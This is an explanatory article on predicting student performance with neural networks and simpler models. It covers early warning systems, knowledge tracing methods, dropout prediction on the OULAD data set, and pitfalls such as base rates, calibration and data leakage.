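# Predicting student performance with neural networks, and what happens when the students change

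## What is predicted about students, and how a prediction becomes a flag

Educational data mining applies statistics and machine learning to the records that schools, universities and learning software keep about their students. *Predicting Student Actions in a Procedural Training Environment* (2025) lists several applications, including reporting to teachers how students use an online course, improving the course itself, recommending material to individual students and predicting their grades. *Privacy-Preserving Personalization in Education* (2025) describes predicting who will succeed as one of the field's oldest problems. Early predictions are useful because a college that learns in week four that a student is heading for a failing grade still has time to offer tutoring, which it mostly wouldn't have in week fourteen.

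### The next answer, the course result and dropout

The smallest prediction is whether a student will answer a single question correctly. For example, a tutoring program might predict whether a student who has solved seven of eleven fraction problems will solve the twelfth. Researchers call this task knowledge tracing. It uses the answer log, which records each exercise, the skill it practises, whether the answer was right, and the order of the answers. *Privacy-Preserving Personalization in Education* traces the methods from the Bayesian models of 1994 to the recurrent neural networks of 2015, which process a sequence one step at a time. The software usually uses the prediction to pick the next exercise, without a person acting on it. If the prediction is wrong, the student spends a few minutes on a problem that is too easy or too hard.

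A second task is to predict how a student will do in a whole course. Much of the data for this comes from the learning platform, the website where students open readings, hand in assignments and take quizzes. *Beyond Grades* (Anido-Rifón, 2026) describes a neural network trained on 4,230 records, each describing one student in one course by 26 measurements from learning and assessment platforms. The network predicts five outcomes during the semester, including exam performance, missing assignments and how much the student procrastinates. An instructor or academic advisor would normally act on such a prediction by sending the student a message or offering tutoring.

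Dropout takes longer to unfold than the other outcomes. Colleges more often speak of retention, meaning that a student comes back for the next term or year. Models for this task draw mainly on administrative records such as grades, credits, attendance, disciplinary incidents and sometimes family income. School counselors and college advisors then decide whom to call in, though in American high schools the job often falls to other staff. In a national survey of early warning systems that the U.S. Department of Education published in September 2016, 34% of the high schools that had one said administrators were mainly responsible for monitoring it, and another 34% named counselors. Most of the rest named student support teams or teachers. The person in charge looked at the data weekly in 44% of these schools and daily in 8%.

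In practice, universities mix different kinds of data. According to Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction*, Georgia State University monitors hundreds of risk indicators for every undergraduate, including logins to the learning platform, missed quizzes and late tuition payments. The system generates tens of thousands of alerts a year, which advisors follow up by phone, email or text.

### How early warning systems spread

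An early warning system scores or sorts students by their risk of failing or leaving, so that staff can step in. It doesn't have to use machine learning. A rule that flags every student whose attendance falls below a cut-off is an early warning system, and for much of their history these systems have been rules of this kind.

In the United States, that history starts with the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which made schools collect far more data at a time when Congress and the public were worried about how many young people were leaving high school without a diploma. In 2007, two research teams published pilot studies from Chicago and Philadelphia. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) credits these studies with the rapid spread of early warning systems that followed, and with the "ABC" indicators of attendance, behavior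 and coursework, which schools already had on file.

Some simple indicators of this kind worked surprisingly well, but most didn't. *Early warning systems and indicators of dropping out of upper secondary school* (Bowers, 2021) describes how Bowers and two co-authors compared 110 dropout predictors from the research literature. The vast majority did no better than a random guess. Among predictors that needed only one year of data, the best was Chicago's "on-track" indicator, which is based on ninth-graders' credits and their low or failing grades in core subjects.

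Schools adopted early warning systems quickly. Education Week (2011) reported that nearly all state and district systems were only a year or two old, too new to judge how well they worked. By the 2014–15 school year, 52% of public high schools had one, according to a U.S. Department of Education survey that sampled 2,142 schools. Large schools were somewhat more likely to have one than small schools (58% versus 48%). Of the schools with a system, 92% used attendance data and 91% used course grades. Fewer than half recorded homelessness or involvement with the criminal justice system, and schools with low graduation rates did so more often than schools with high ones. On average, a school used six indicators to trigger help.

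Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025) relays a newer federal finding that 62% of public schools used a universal screening tool in 2024–25, drawing on student-level data to identify students at risk. This figure can't be read as growth over the earlier one, because the survey covered public schools of every level and a screening tool isn't necessarily a dropout warning system. Education Week (2025) described "student-success systems", which add work on students' sense of connection to school, as the next generation of early warning systems. Balana (2026), in *Building & Sustaining Success*, writes that the GRAD Partnership, the program she directs, has supported these systems in middle and high schools for three years. In India, more than 10,000 schools in the state of Andhra Pradesh were using a machine-learning dropout predictor built by Microsoft, according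 to a 2019 report cited by Bowers.

*2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026) found that 72% of the technology chiefs who replied said their institution had early alerts and student intervention systems. 54% said their college used predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early, 55% said it used them to predict enrollment and retention, and 17% said it didn't use them for student success. These numbers are rough, since only 130 of the 2,379 people surveyed answered. The percentages also don't separate neural networks from simpler models. An early alert can be just an instructor ticking a box about a student who has stopped coming, which is presumably why alerts are more common than predictions.

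Colleges that have a system cannot always use it well. In *2025 Survey of College and University Student Success Administrators* (Flaherty, 2025), 40% of the administrators rated their college highly effective at collecting data on student success, and 35% at using the data to make decisions. *The Priority?* (Flaherty, 2026), which surveyed 271 administrators a year later, found that many colleges were still struggling with both, and with finding staff time. In one of the larger new projects, Austin Community College in Texas is trying to get students help sooner after an alert. In autumn 2026 it began rolling out a platform that will combine records on about 46,000 students. Its chancellor said in *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success* (Bay, 2026) that early alerts are a good step but that too much bureaucracy stands between the alert and, say, a tutoring appointment.

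### From records to a risk score

A developer builds a predictive model from a table of past students, with one row per student. The columns the model may use, such as quiz average, days since last login and credits earned so far, are its features. Another column holds the label, the outcome the model should learn to predict, such as "failed the course". Somebody has to choose how to define the label, because a student who transfers to another university may count as a dropout in one college's records and as a success in another's. The features also need a cutoff date, since a model meant for week four can use only what the college has on record by then.

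The developer then splits the table into training data and test data. The model learns from the training data and makes predictions for the test data, whose labels the developer withholds until the predictions are made. Without this step, a flexible model can look accurate only because it has fitted the quirks of the students it was trained on.

A neural network computes a student's risk from the features in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is max(0, z), which replaces a negative sum z with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on. A final unit converts its sum to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and this number is the predicted probability of failing.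 Without the nonlinear functions between them, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, which cannot represent, for example, that rare logins are a bad sign for students with weak quiz marks but mean little for students with strong ones.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how bad the predictions are. A standard loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really happened. If a student failed and the network had put the risk at 80%, the loss is 0.22; if it had put the risk at 10%, the loss is 2.30. For every weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step, called gradient descent, many thousands of times. Without its hidden layers, the network would be logistic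 regression, the much older method behind many of the early warning models in use.

### From a score to a flag

To turn a predicted risk, such as 0.37, into a decision, the college has to pick a threshold, and the system flags every student whose score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more of the students who will fail, but it also raises more false alarms, which are flags on students who would have passed, and takes up more of the advisors' time. Bowers points out that a predictor can do very well on one side of this trade-off and badly on the other. For example, every student with a certain combination of warning signs may drop out, even though hardly any of the dropouts have that combination.

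Researchers mostly use AUC, short for "area under the curve", to compare models without first choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of failing students that a model correctly flags against the share of passing students that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen student who failed a higher score than a randomly chosen student who passed, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

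AUC depends only on the order of a model's scores. Halving every score doesn't change the AUC, even though a student with a true risk of 60% now appears to have a risk of 30%. The halved scores are no longer calibrated, which means they don't match how often students actually fail. In a calibrated model, about 30% of the students given a 30% risk fail. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model can be calibrated without distinguishing between students. If 15% of a class fails, a model that gives every student a risk of 15% is calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and an advisor can't use it to decide who needs help.

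Suppose 150 of the 1,000 students in a course will fail. At its chosen threshold, the model flags 80% of the students who will fail and 20% of those who will pass. That produces 120 correct flags and 170 false alarms, so 41% of the 290 students on the advisor's list will fail. The list leaves out the other 30 students who will fail.

The next year 100 of the 1,000 students will fail. Perhaps the university raised its entry requirements. Suppose the model is exactly as good as before at telling the two groups apart:

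| | 150 of 1,000 fail | 100 of 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 120 | 80 |
| False alarms | 170 | 180 |
| Missed students | 30 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 41% | 31% |

The flags have become worse although the model hasn't changed. The reason is the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome. If b is the base rate, s the share of failing students the model catches and f the share of passing students it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

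s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, a base rate of 5% would bring it down to 17%.

The usual measures can fail to show this change. If the model's only scores are flagged and not flagged, its AUC is 0.80 in both years, because AUC compares failing students with passing ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Plain accuracy, the share of all students the model classifies correctly, is also 80% in both years. Accuracy is a poor measure here anyway, because flagging nobody would have been right for 85% of students in the first year and 90% in the second. Calibration does show the change. If the model learned from the first year to give flagged students a 41% risk of failing and everyone else 4%, those risks add up to about 139 expected failures in the second year, when 100 students actually fail.

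Bowers reports a study of more than 5,000 American students in which two patterns of grades, one declining and one low but slowly rising, included 25% of the students and over 90% of those who later dropped out. The study used growth mixture modelling, a statistical technique that groups students by how their grades change over time, rather than a neural network. Even if that quarter of the students had included every dropout, its dropout rate could be at most four times the overall rate. If a school where 10% of students drop out flagged a quarter of its students this way, at least 60% of the flags would be false alarms.

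That study also found its patterns and counted its dropouts in the same students, whose outcomes were already known. A school that wants to use its result, or a neural network, has to make predictions about students whose outcomes are still unknown. The model learns from students who have finished the course or left the institution, because only they have labels. It is then applied to students who have just arrived, whose preparation, teachers and exams may differ. The outcome may be years away. Wisconsin's statewide dropout system, which Perdomo and colleagues studied, scores children as early as grade 5, eight school years before they are due to graduate. The worked example changed only the base rate and held the 80% and the 20% fixed. In a real new cohort those percentages can change too, and the college can't measure them until the grades are in, when it is too late to help the students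 the model missed.

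## Networks that predict a student's next answer

A tutoring program produces a label every time a student answers a question, whereas the labels for a dropout model may take years to arrive. One online learning platform, studied in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025), logged almost 70 million attempted problems in the 2020–21 school year. With this much data, researchers have tried many kinds of neural network for knowledge tracing, usually comparing them with a much simpler method from the 1990s.

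### Bayesian knowledge tracing

That method is Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced. It assumes that a student either has mastered a skill or hasn't. Nobody can observe this directly, so the program keeps a probability of mastery for each student and skill, and revises it after every answer. As Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, explain, BKT needs four numbers per skill:

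- the chance that a student has mastered the skill before the first exercise
- the chance of learning it from one exercise to the next
- the chance of guessing right without mastery
- the chance of a slip, meaning a wrong answer despite mastery

Suppose a new student has a 40% chance of having already mastered a skill, a 15% chance of learning it from each exercise, a 20% chance of guessing right without it and a 10% chance of slipping despite having mastered it. The student's first answer will be right with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, where the first term is mastery without a slip and the second is a lucky guess. If the answer is right, Bayes' rule raises the probability of mastery to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. The student may also have learned the skill from the exercise, so the program adds 15% of the remaining 0.25, which gives 0.79. The predicted chance of a right answer on the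 next exercise is then 75%. If the first answer is wrong, the probability of mastery drops to 0.04 / 0.52 = 0.08, the learning step raises it to 0.22, and the predicted chance of a right answer on the next exercise is 35%.

A teacher can understand every number in this calculation. But BKT models each skill separately, so a student's trouble with square roots doesn't change the estimate for quadratic equations. The original version also assumes that students never forget, and it can't represent that some students are better than others at everything.

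### Deep knowledge tracing

*Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) replaced the separate copies with a single recurrent network that reads a student's answers to all exercises in order. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) first turns each answer into a list of zeros with a single 1. For M exercises the list has 2M places, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer to each exercise. With three exercises, on fractions, decimals and percentages, a right answer on decimals could be (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a wrong one (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). When there are too many exercises for this, the network gets a shorter random vector for each combination of exercise and result.

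The network's record of the student is another list of numbers, the hidden state. Piech and colleagues used 200 of them. If xₜ is the encoded answer at step t and hₜ is the hidden state after it, the simplest version of the network computes

hₜ = tanh(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b).

Training sets the weights Wₓ and Wₕ and the constants b. The function tanh squeezes each sum to between −1 and 1. The new state mixes the latest answer with the old state.

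The order of a student's answers can affect the prediction even in a toy network with one hidden unit. Suppose the unit's state h starts at 0. After each answer, the network multiplies h by 0.5, adds 1 if the answer was right or subtracts 1 if it was wrong, and takes the tanh of the result as the new h. A right answer takes h to tanh(1) = 0.76, and a wrong answer after it takes h to tanh(0.38 − 1) = −0.55. The same two answers in the opposite order end at +0.55. If the network uses 1/(1 + e^(−2h)) as the probability that the next answer is right, it predicts 25% when the wrong answer came last and 75% when the right answer came last.

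The full model mostly uses long short-term memory (LSTM) units, a more complicated design in which a unit keeps its value until a "forget gate" clears it. This makes it easier for an early answer to affect a much later prediction.

At each step, the network outputs M probabilities, one for each exercise, of the student getting that exercise right if it comes next. The program looks up the probability for the exercise that actually comes next, and only that one affects the loss at that step. The loss is the usual log loss, summed over all of the student's answers.

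DKT can predict every exercise in the bank at once, but it doesn't estimate whether the student has mastered a skill. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) estimates mastery by averaging the network's predictions over the exercises that belong to each skill. It also describes a defect of the original network, whose predicted chance of success sometimes fell after a right answer or rose after a wrong one. A later version of DKT corrects this. The cause of such behavior is hard to find inside the network. For 50 skills, Khajah and colleagues count roughly 250,000 adjustable numbers in DKT and 200 in BKT.

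### Attention and forgetting

A recurrent network has to compress a student's whole history into a state of fixed length. *A Self-Attentive model for Knowledge Tracing* (Pandey and Karypis, 2019) introduced SAKT, a model that instead looks back at the individual answers and computes how relevant each one is to the next exercise. It does this with attention, the mechanism that language models also use.

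SAKT turns the next exercise into a vector called the query, and each past answer into two vectors, a key and a value. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry and adding up the results gives a relevance score. If the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of the vectors, then

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to 1. If three past answers have scores of 2, 0 and 0 after the division by √d, the first gets 79% of the weight and the other two share the rest. The network uses these weights to average the value vectors, and further layers turn the average into a probability. For one student about to do an exercise on scale factors, the trained network put 99% of the weight on an earlier mistake in dividing fractions.

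SAKT encodes an answer's position in the sequence, but nothing in it makes older answers count for less. *Context-Aware Attentive Knowledge Tracing* (Ghosh, Heffernan and Lan, 2020) adds this decay in a model called AKT, which multiplies each score by e^(−θd), where d is now the distance back to the past answer and θ is a decay rate that the network learns. If θd is 1, a score of 2 shrinks to 0.74, and its term in the softmax total falls from e² = 7.4 to e^0.74 = 2.1.

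AKT measures the distance to a past exercise by multiplying the number of steps back by the share of the total relevance that falls on the exercises in between. Suppose a student does one exercise on prime numbers, then eight on Venn diagrams, and then meets prime numbers again. The first exercise is nine steps back, but the Venn diagrams add little distance because they have little relevance to prime numbers. AKT also runs several attention calculations side by side, each with its own decay rate. For one student, one of them drew on as many as 20 past answers and another mainly on the last three to five.

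The decay helps prediction. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced it with ordinary position vectors, AUC, which measures how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, fell by 0.007 on one data set and by 0.046 to 0.056 on the other three. This doesn't show that the network has measured forgetting, because recent answers can be a better guide for other reasons. Khajah and colleagues point out that a student who got the last question wrong because of a distraction may well still be distracted.

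### Skill labels or question numbers

In all these models, the "exercise" can be a skill, such as adding fractions, or one particular question. If the network gets skill labels, it treats every question on adding fractions as the same question, however hard each one is. If it gets question numbers, it can learn how hard each question is, but only from the students who have answered it.

Often, few students have answered a given question. The standard benchmark comes from ASSISTments, an online math tutor, and covers the 2009–10 school year. The version that Ghosh and colleagues used has 325,637 answers to 16,891 questions, or about 19 per question. Grouping the same data into 110 skills gives almost 3,000 answers per skill. Identifying each question separately also makes the network much bigger. Lee and colleagues' SAKT network had about 263,000 parameters when it was given skills and 12.4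 million when it was given questions, and the bigger version lost accuracy fastest as it aged over five school years.

AKT represents questions using an idea from the Rasch model, a classic method in educational testing. The vector for a question is c + μv, where c represents the skill, v represents how questions on that skill vary, and μ is a single number for the question's difficulty. Each additional question then requires one new number instead of a whole vector. On ASSISTments data from 2017, this raised AKT's AUC from 0.728 to 0.770, and the same change raised DKT's from 0.726 to 0.754.

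### How much the networks gained

Piech and colleagues reported that deep knowledge tracing (DKT) predicted students' answers much better than Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT). On the ASSISTments benchmark, DKT had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.67 for BKT and 0.69 for the best earlier result. On data from 47,495 students of Khan Academy, a free learning website, DKT had an AUC of 0.85 and BKT had 0.68.

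Khajah and colleagues reran BKT on the ASSISTments data and got an AUC of 0.73. They suspect that the earlier, lower figure came from computing BKT's AUC skill by skill and then averaging, while DKT's AUC was computed on all answers pooled. Pooled AUC also reflects how well a model separates easy skills from hard ones. When they added forgetting to BKT, its AUC rose to 0.83. They also added differences in ability between students and an automatic regrouping of exercises into skills. With all three extensions, BKT did about as well as DKT on average over four data sets. They attributed DKT's success to its flexibility in picking up fairly simple patterns, such as the influence of recent answers, rather than to a deep representation of knowledge. *Back to the Basics* (2016) reported that neural networks predicted less well than Bayesian versions of item response theory, which in its simplest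 form predicts an answer from the student's ability minus the question's difficulty.

DKT's 0.86 was too high. In 2016, Xiong and colleagues showed that the public data set contained duplicate rows and that the DKT team had misunderstood its format, as Gervet, Schneider and colleagues recount in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* Questions that involve several skills also inflate the score. Researchers usually prepare the data by repeating the student's answer once for each skill, so the network can read the result in one row and "predict" it in the next. When Ghosh and colleagues merged these rows, DKT's AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.762. Since the BKT rerun used the same split of the data as the original DKT paper, its 0.83 is probably inflated as well.

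In 2020, Gervet and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing the main methods on nine data sets. DKT did best on five and logistic regression on the other four. The logistic regression used the student's ability, the question's difficulty, and counts of the student's earlier right and wrong answers, both overall and on the skill in question. On four of the five data sets where DKT did best, it led by 0.007 to 0.029 in AUC. On the fifth it led by 0.056, but this fell to 0.016 when repeated attempts at the same question were excluded.

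The best method depended on the data. DKT overfitted when few students had answered each question, and it did best with a lot of data or when students went through the material in a fixed order. In an experiment with one large data set, it began to outperform logistic regression at about a million answers. Other methods did better on data sets with thousands of answers per student, and on one of these DKT stopped improving after about 1,000 answers per student. The best models were also poorly calibrated on some data sets, which is a problem for a program that moves a student on to the next topic once the predicted chance of success is high enough.

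SAKT did worse than DKT on all nine data sets. Pandey and Karypis had reported an AUC of 0.854 on ASSISTments data from 2015, but Gervet and colleagues got 0.73 on those data and Ghosh and colleagues got 0.72.

### Language models

A network that is given only a question's number can't learn anything about the question until some students have answered it, but a large language model can read the question itself. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sensibly argues that such a model still has to perform well on the standard next-answer task, and that a demonstration with a clever prompt isn't enough.

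On that test, language models have done badly when researchers only prompted them. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) predicted 64,000 answers by 1,600 students whose answers were not used in training. Always predicting a right answer would have been correct 66.5% of the time. DKT reached 71.8% and SAKT 72.7%. None of the four prompted language models beat 66.5%, though a small Llama model reached 71.0% after further training on student answers (fine-tuning). Making 40 predictions a year for each of 100,000 students would cost less than $2 with DKT or SAKT and between $1,230 and $24,741 with the language models. Most of the team work at Eedi, a math learning platform. They chose small or cheap language models, so the results don't settle what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

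In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) tested four larger open models, with 70 to 120 billion parameters, on ASSISTments questions with their full text. The best model was only about five percentage points more accurate than always predicting that the student would answer correctly, which would have been right 51.3% of the time.

Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025), in *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, got a very different result by fine-tuning. They wrote out each student's history as text, with every question, its answer options and the word "Correct" or "Incorrect", and trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to predict that word for the next question. Its AUC on public data from Eedi was 0.903, while DKT's was 0.732. The AUC fell to 0.846 when skill tags replaced the question text, and to 0.771 with question numbers alone. The text also helped with new questions.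 The language model did as well on ten questions kept out of the training data as on familiar ones, while the older networks did clearly worse.

These findings are hard to reconcile. Both teams also fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but one team's model beat the always-right guess by 4.5 percentage points and the other's by about 14. The data sets differ, but longer student histories probably don't explain the gap, since half the students in the public Eedi data had 32 answers or fewer. It's also unclear why the question text helps so much on familiar questions. The Eedi data contain about 1,150 answers per question, which should be enough for a network to learn how hard a question is from its identifying number alone. When Norris and colleagues gave AKT a numerical summary of the question text, its AUC didn't improve. They tested their own method on only one data set, and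 its AUC of 0.90 is far above everything else in the field, so somebody should repeat the experiment on other data before a platform relies on the method.

### The wrong answers that models miss

A tutoring program mainly needs to know which questions a student will get wrong. *Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), citing Yamkovenko and colleagues, reports that knowledge tracing models typically fail to predict many wrong answers in real use.

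Accuracy can hide this, because a model that always predicts a right answer is already correct about two thirds of the time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also published F1 scores, which average how well a model identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Together with the accuracy, these scores determine roughly how many wrong answers each model caught:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers mistaken for wrong |
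|---|---|---|---|
| SAKT | 72.7% | 46% | 14% |
| DKT | 71.8% | 41% | 13% |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 71.0% | 26% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 66.5% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 64.6% | 23% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 58.6% | 68% | 46% |

Even the better networks failed to predict more than half of students' wrong answers. The fine-tuned Llama model was almost as accurate as DKT but predicted far fewer of the wrong answers. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, predicted failure much more often than students failed. In the ASSISTments test, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters correctly predicted 85.4% of right answers but only 12.6% of wrong ones. Worden and colleagues warn that a tutor biased toward predicting right answers would systematically fail to recognize struggling students. It would keep giving them harder problems.

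Part of the trouble is that researchers usually take any probability above 50% as a prediction that the student will answer correctly, and when most answers are right, most probabilities are above 50%. If a well-calibrated network gives 1,000 answers a 60% chance of being right, about 400 of them will be wrong and the network will miss them all. Something like this probably happened with the DKT model that Norris and colleagues used for comparison. Its accuracy and F1 score are what a model would get by predicting a right answer every time, although its AUC of 0.73 means that its probabilities separated likely mistakes from unlikely ones to some extent. A platform could fix this by treating every question with a predicted chance of success below, say, 70% as a likely mistake, though this would also cause more false alarms. It couldn't do the same with the prompted models in the table, which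 answered only yes or no.

No threshold will catch all the mistakes, because some of them are slips. In the BKT example, a student who has mastered the skill still gets one exercise in ten wrong, and nothing in the student's history indicates which one. *Uncertainty-aware Knowledge Tracing* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2025) represents what a student knows as a probability distribution instead of a fixed vector, to try to keep slips and lucky guesses from misleading the network.

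## Networks that predict course results and dropout, and how to test them

Most research on predicting dropout uses records that outsiders can't check. Of the 70 studies that Setiawan, Noersasongko and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Imbalanced Multi-class Prediction of Student Drop-out and Graduation*, 62 used an institution's private data. For online courses, many researchers instead use the Open University Learning Analytics Dataset (OULAD), which anyone can download.

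### From clicks to a risk score

OULAD covers 22 runs of seven courses at the Open University, a British distance-learning university, in 2013 and 2014. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) counts 28,785 students and 32,593 registrations, since some students registered more than once. The tables contain the students' backgrounds, registration dates, assignments, scores and final results, and about 10.6 million records of clicks on the learning platform. Students passed in 47% of registrations and failed or withdrew in the other 53%. Most studies combine failing and withdrawing into one outcome. *Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* (2026) warns that findings from these courses don't automatically apply to today's courses.

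Each click record lists a student, a course run, a page, a day and a number of clicks. Day 0 is the start of the course, and earlier clicks have negative days. To make a prediction after four weeks, a developer deletes everything from day 28 onward and adds up the remaining clicks by week. Suppose a student clicked 120 times in week one, 80 in week two, 15 in week three and not at all in week four, and missed the assignment due on day 19. The click table has no record for week four, so the developer must add a zero. Each week can also have other columns, such as the number of active days and the average score so far.

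A feed-forward network, the layered kind described at the start, takes a fixed list of features, usually summaries such as total clicks. A toy version could have two features, a and m, and two hidden units. Feature a is the student's total clicks relative to the average, in standard deviations, and m is 1 if the student missed the first assignment and 0 otherwise. The hidden units are max(0, m − a − 0.5) and max(0, a). The final unit computes 1.5 times the first, minus the second, minus 0.6, and converts the result to a probability. If the student in the example has a = −0.5 and missed the assignment, the hidden units are 1 and 0, and the risk is 71%. If the same student had handed it in, the risk would be 35%. For a very active student with a = 1, the risk is 17% with or without the assignment. Logistic regression can't represent this pattern unless the developer adds a feature that combines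 clicks and assignments.

A recurrent network processes the weeks one at a time. In the LSTM version, each unit has a cell value c, which it updates every week, and an output h:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

Here gₜ is the new information from week t, a number between −1 and 1. The three gates are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old value stays, the input gate iₜ sets how much of the new information goes in, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the result goes out. The network computes all four from the week's data and the previous week's outputs, using weights it learned in training. For example, a missed assignment could set a cell to −0.9. If the forget gate stays at 0.95 and nothing new comes in, 60% of that value remains after ten weeks. With a forget gate of 0.5, only 0.1% would remain. After the last week, a final unit turns the outputs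 into a risk.

At week four, this memory can't help much, because the sequence has only four steps and a feed-forward network can take each week's clicks as a separate feature. An LSTM can help more late in a course, or with finer data such as the daily sequences that Sartana, Juanita and colleagues (2026) propose in *Temporal Models for Early At-risk Student Detection*.

On real data, predictions at week four are only moderately good. In *An Incremental Knowledge-Graph Learner Digital Twin for Evidence-Grounded Early Warning*, Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026) trained models on the 2013 runs of six OULAD courses and tested them on the 2014 runs. A network that applies attention to a student's features had an average AUC of 0.735 at week four.

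The paper also gives predictions for two real students at week eight, made with boosted trees instead of a network. The first had handed in neither of the two assignments due by then and hadn't visited the site for 22 days. The model estimated the risk at 93%, and the student failed. The second had scored 64 on the first assignment and had visited the site the day before, but hadn't handed in the second assignment. The model estimated the risk at 52%, just above the 50% threshold, so this student was flagged too. The student handed in the assignment one day later, scored 72 and passed.

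### Networks against simpler models

Boosted trees are the main alternative to neural networks on this kind of data. The method builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. A random forest instead averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data.

In a second paper, Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, compared ten kinds of model on OULAD, including a feed-forward network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. This time they split the students at random. The table shows the AUC of the main models in both papers:

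| Model | Random split, week 8 | 2014 runs, week 4 | 2014 runs, week 8 | 2014 runs, week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.860 | 0.735 | 0.809 | 0.842 |
| Random forest | 0.858 | 0.725 | 0.795 | 0.840 |
| Neural network | 0.855 | 0.735 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression | 0.820 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The network never beat the best tree-based model by more than a tiny margin, and it fell behind as the course went on. In the random-split comparison, the boosted trees also had the best Brier score, at 0.151, compared with 0.155 for the network and 0.175 for logistic regression. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A better network might still do better, because the random-split comparison used fixed settings for every model, and networks tend to need more tuning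 than trees. The comparison also didn't include sequence models such as the LSTM, which were left for future work.

A third comparison used tuned models and still found no advantage for networks. In *Temporal Dropout Risk in Learning Analytics*, da Silva, Longo and Eicher (2026) used OULAD to test 14 survival models, which predict both whether and when a student will withdraw. Among the models that used summaries of the early weeks, some of them neural, a version of the random forest did best on both ranking and Brier score. The researchers caution that the differences may not be statistically significant. They are more confident that, in all the models, what students did from week to week mattered more than their background.

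Very early in a course, even logistic regression can be enough. In *Interpretable Predictive Modeling for Educational Equity*, Shaikhanova, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025) made predictions on day 14 and tested them on later course runs. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.783 and boosted trees 0.789. A set of three hand-written rules, such as flagging anyone with fewer than 50 clicks, reached 0.640. After two weeks, the data contain little beyond whether a student has been active, and only 12% had completed a graded assignment.

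TabPFN, a newer kind of network, might do better. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and its developers trained it in advance to make predictions from tables. Given a table of past students and a new student's data, it predicts the new student's outcome without further training. *TabPFN* (2025) quotes the developers' claim that it beats all earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A single OULAD course run is well within that limit, with about 1,500 registrations. But none of the OULAD comparisons above that list their models include TabPFN, and results from medicine are mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) tested a later version, TabPFN-3, on eight clinical data sets. TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees on diabetes data (0.842 against 0.828) but did worse than them on intensive-care records from the MIMIC database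 (0.792 against 0.819). A college that wanted to try TabPFN would have to run its own comparison.

### When the test gives away the answer

The choice between a network and boosted trees changed the AUC by at most 0.024 in the table above, but mistakes in testing can change it by ten times as much. The most common mistake is data leakage, where the model gets information in the test that it wouldn't have in real use.

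Suppose a developer wants to predict outcomes on day 7, using the number of assignments each student has handed in. The assessment table covers the whole course, so counting every submission in it includes work handed in after day 7. A student who withdrew in month three has few submissions, so the outcome can almost be read from the count. The same problem occurs if the developer adds up a student's clicks before removing the records from after day 7.

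Lê and colleagues designed a procedure called LEAP, the Leakage-Excluded Early-Availability Protocol, to prevent this:

1. Choose the prediction date and delete all later records from every table.
2. Only then combine the tables and compute the features.
3. For each group of features, note the latest record used, and stop the program if it is later than the prediction date.
4. Fit any scaling of the features on the training students alone.
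5. Leave out information that may not have been available in time, or state the assumption that it was.

The last step matters for OULAD because it records when a student handed in an assignment but not when the score came back. Lê and colleagues assumed that scores were available immediately. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) repeated its analysis with all scores delayed by one, two and four weeks, a simple check that other studies could copy.

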